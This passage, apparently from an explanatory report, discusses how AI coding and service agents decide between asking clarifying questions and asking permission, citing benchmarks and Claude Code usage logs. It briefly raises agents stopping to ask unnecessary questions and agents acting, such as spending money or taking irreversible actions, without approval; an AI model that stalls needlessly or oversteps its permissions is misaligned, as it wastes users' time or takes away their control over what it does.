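The stronger prompt worked like a higher confidence threshold for Llama, which asked about nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code before asking would have appeared not to ask.

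Reading the code before asking questions seems to be a good habit. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked about what it couldn't find there. It obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with a third fewer questions. DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about details of the code that the person reporting the fault wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software tasks, similarly counts a question as useful only if the answer is likely to help with the task and a typical user could give it.

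These models are now old, but newer agents still fail to ask some necessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) gives agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a separate procedure for finding and filtering questions. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands.

The strongest recent models do well when told to ask questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent had to ask all its questions before writing any code. One copy of the agent then built the software, while another answered questions about what the client wanted, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund.

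GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions and delivered software that passed every test in 67% of the jobs, the highest figures among nine models. Models that understood the requirements better also built better software, with a correlation of 0.89. A more capable model is likely to do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that asking caused the success.

Li and colleagues also looked at when real clients revealed the requirements missing from their first message. On average, 69% of these appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. The rest came later, perhaps because nobody had asked or because the client hadn't yet thought of them. The simulated client knew every requirement from the start, so an agent that asks everything in advance may do worse with a real client.

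### What developers' logs show

Anthropic examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. One would expect this from an agent that responds to its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments.

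By contrast, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely stopped to ask in nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work in another 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' saved versions.

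The two findings may be compatible. About 69% of the *SWE-chat* sessions also came from Claude Code, and an agent can ask more often than users interrupt while still asking in only a small share of turns. Not every objection means the agent should have asked a question, because an agent can understand a request perfectly and still write faulty code. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions probably answered questions the agent should have asked.

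Anthropic also had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped.

| Reason for stopping | Share | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's preference |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts about the problem |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user's meaning |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | Access |
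| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

The first and third reasons, which together account for 48% of stops, concern what the user wants. Counting every stop as a clarifying question would therefore give about twice the true number.

### Permission when the goal is clear

A request for permission differs from a clarifying question because an agent may need it even when it has no doubt about the goal. Suppose the user has chosen an economy seat and a payment card, and the agent has found the right flight. If the reward measures only whether the booking matches the user's wishes, another question has no value, since no answer would lead to a better booking. But the user may still want to approve the payment, and their answer changes what the agent is allowed to do. *Proactive Service Agents* counts this as a separate reason for asking.

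For this reason, a designer shouldn't use the same calculation to decide when an agent asks for clarification and when it asks for permission. An agent that is 99% sure of the goal has little reason to ask what the user means, but its confidence doesn't authorise it to spend money. Telephone systems handled permission with fixed rules, such as requiring the caller to give a password before any money moved.

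Approval is also a poor substitute for clarification. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. A user asked to approve saving a file can tell that saving it is harmless, but not that the report inside uses the wrong quarters. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The drop in step-by-step approval doesn't show that experienced users want fewer questions about what they meant.

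Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells such agents, so it has an interest in the answer, but its figures suggest a narrower rule of asking permission only before irreversible actions. Only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public service appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that could recognise them would ask about once in every 125 calls.

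In a short task, one question can be both an explicit confirmation and a request for permission to pay, as in "Shall I book the economy seat for $310 on your Visa card?" In a long task, the agent should check what the user wants and ask for permission at different times. It should ask which quarters the user means before it builds the report, but wait to ask for permission to send the report until the user can read it.
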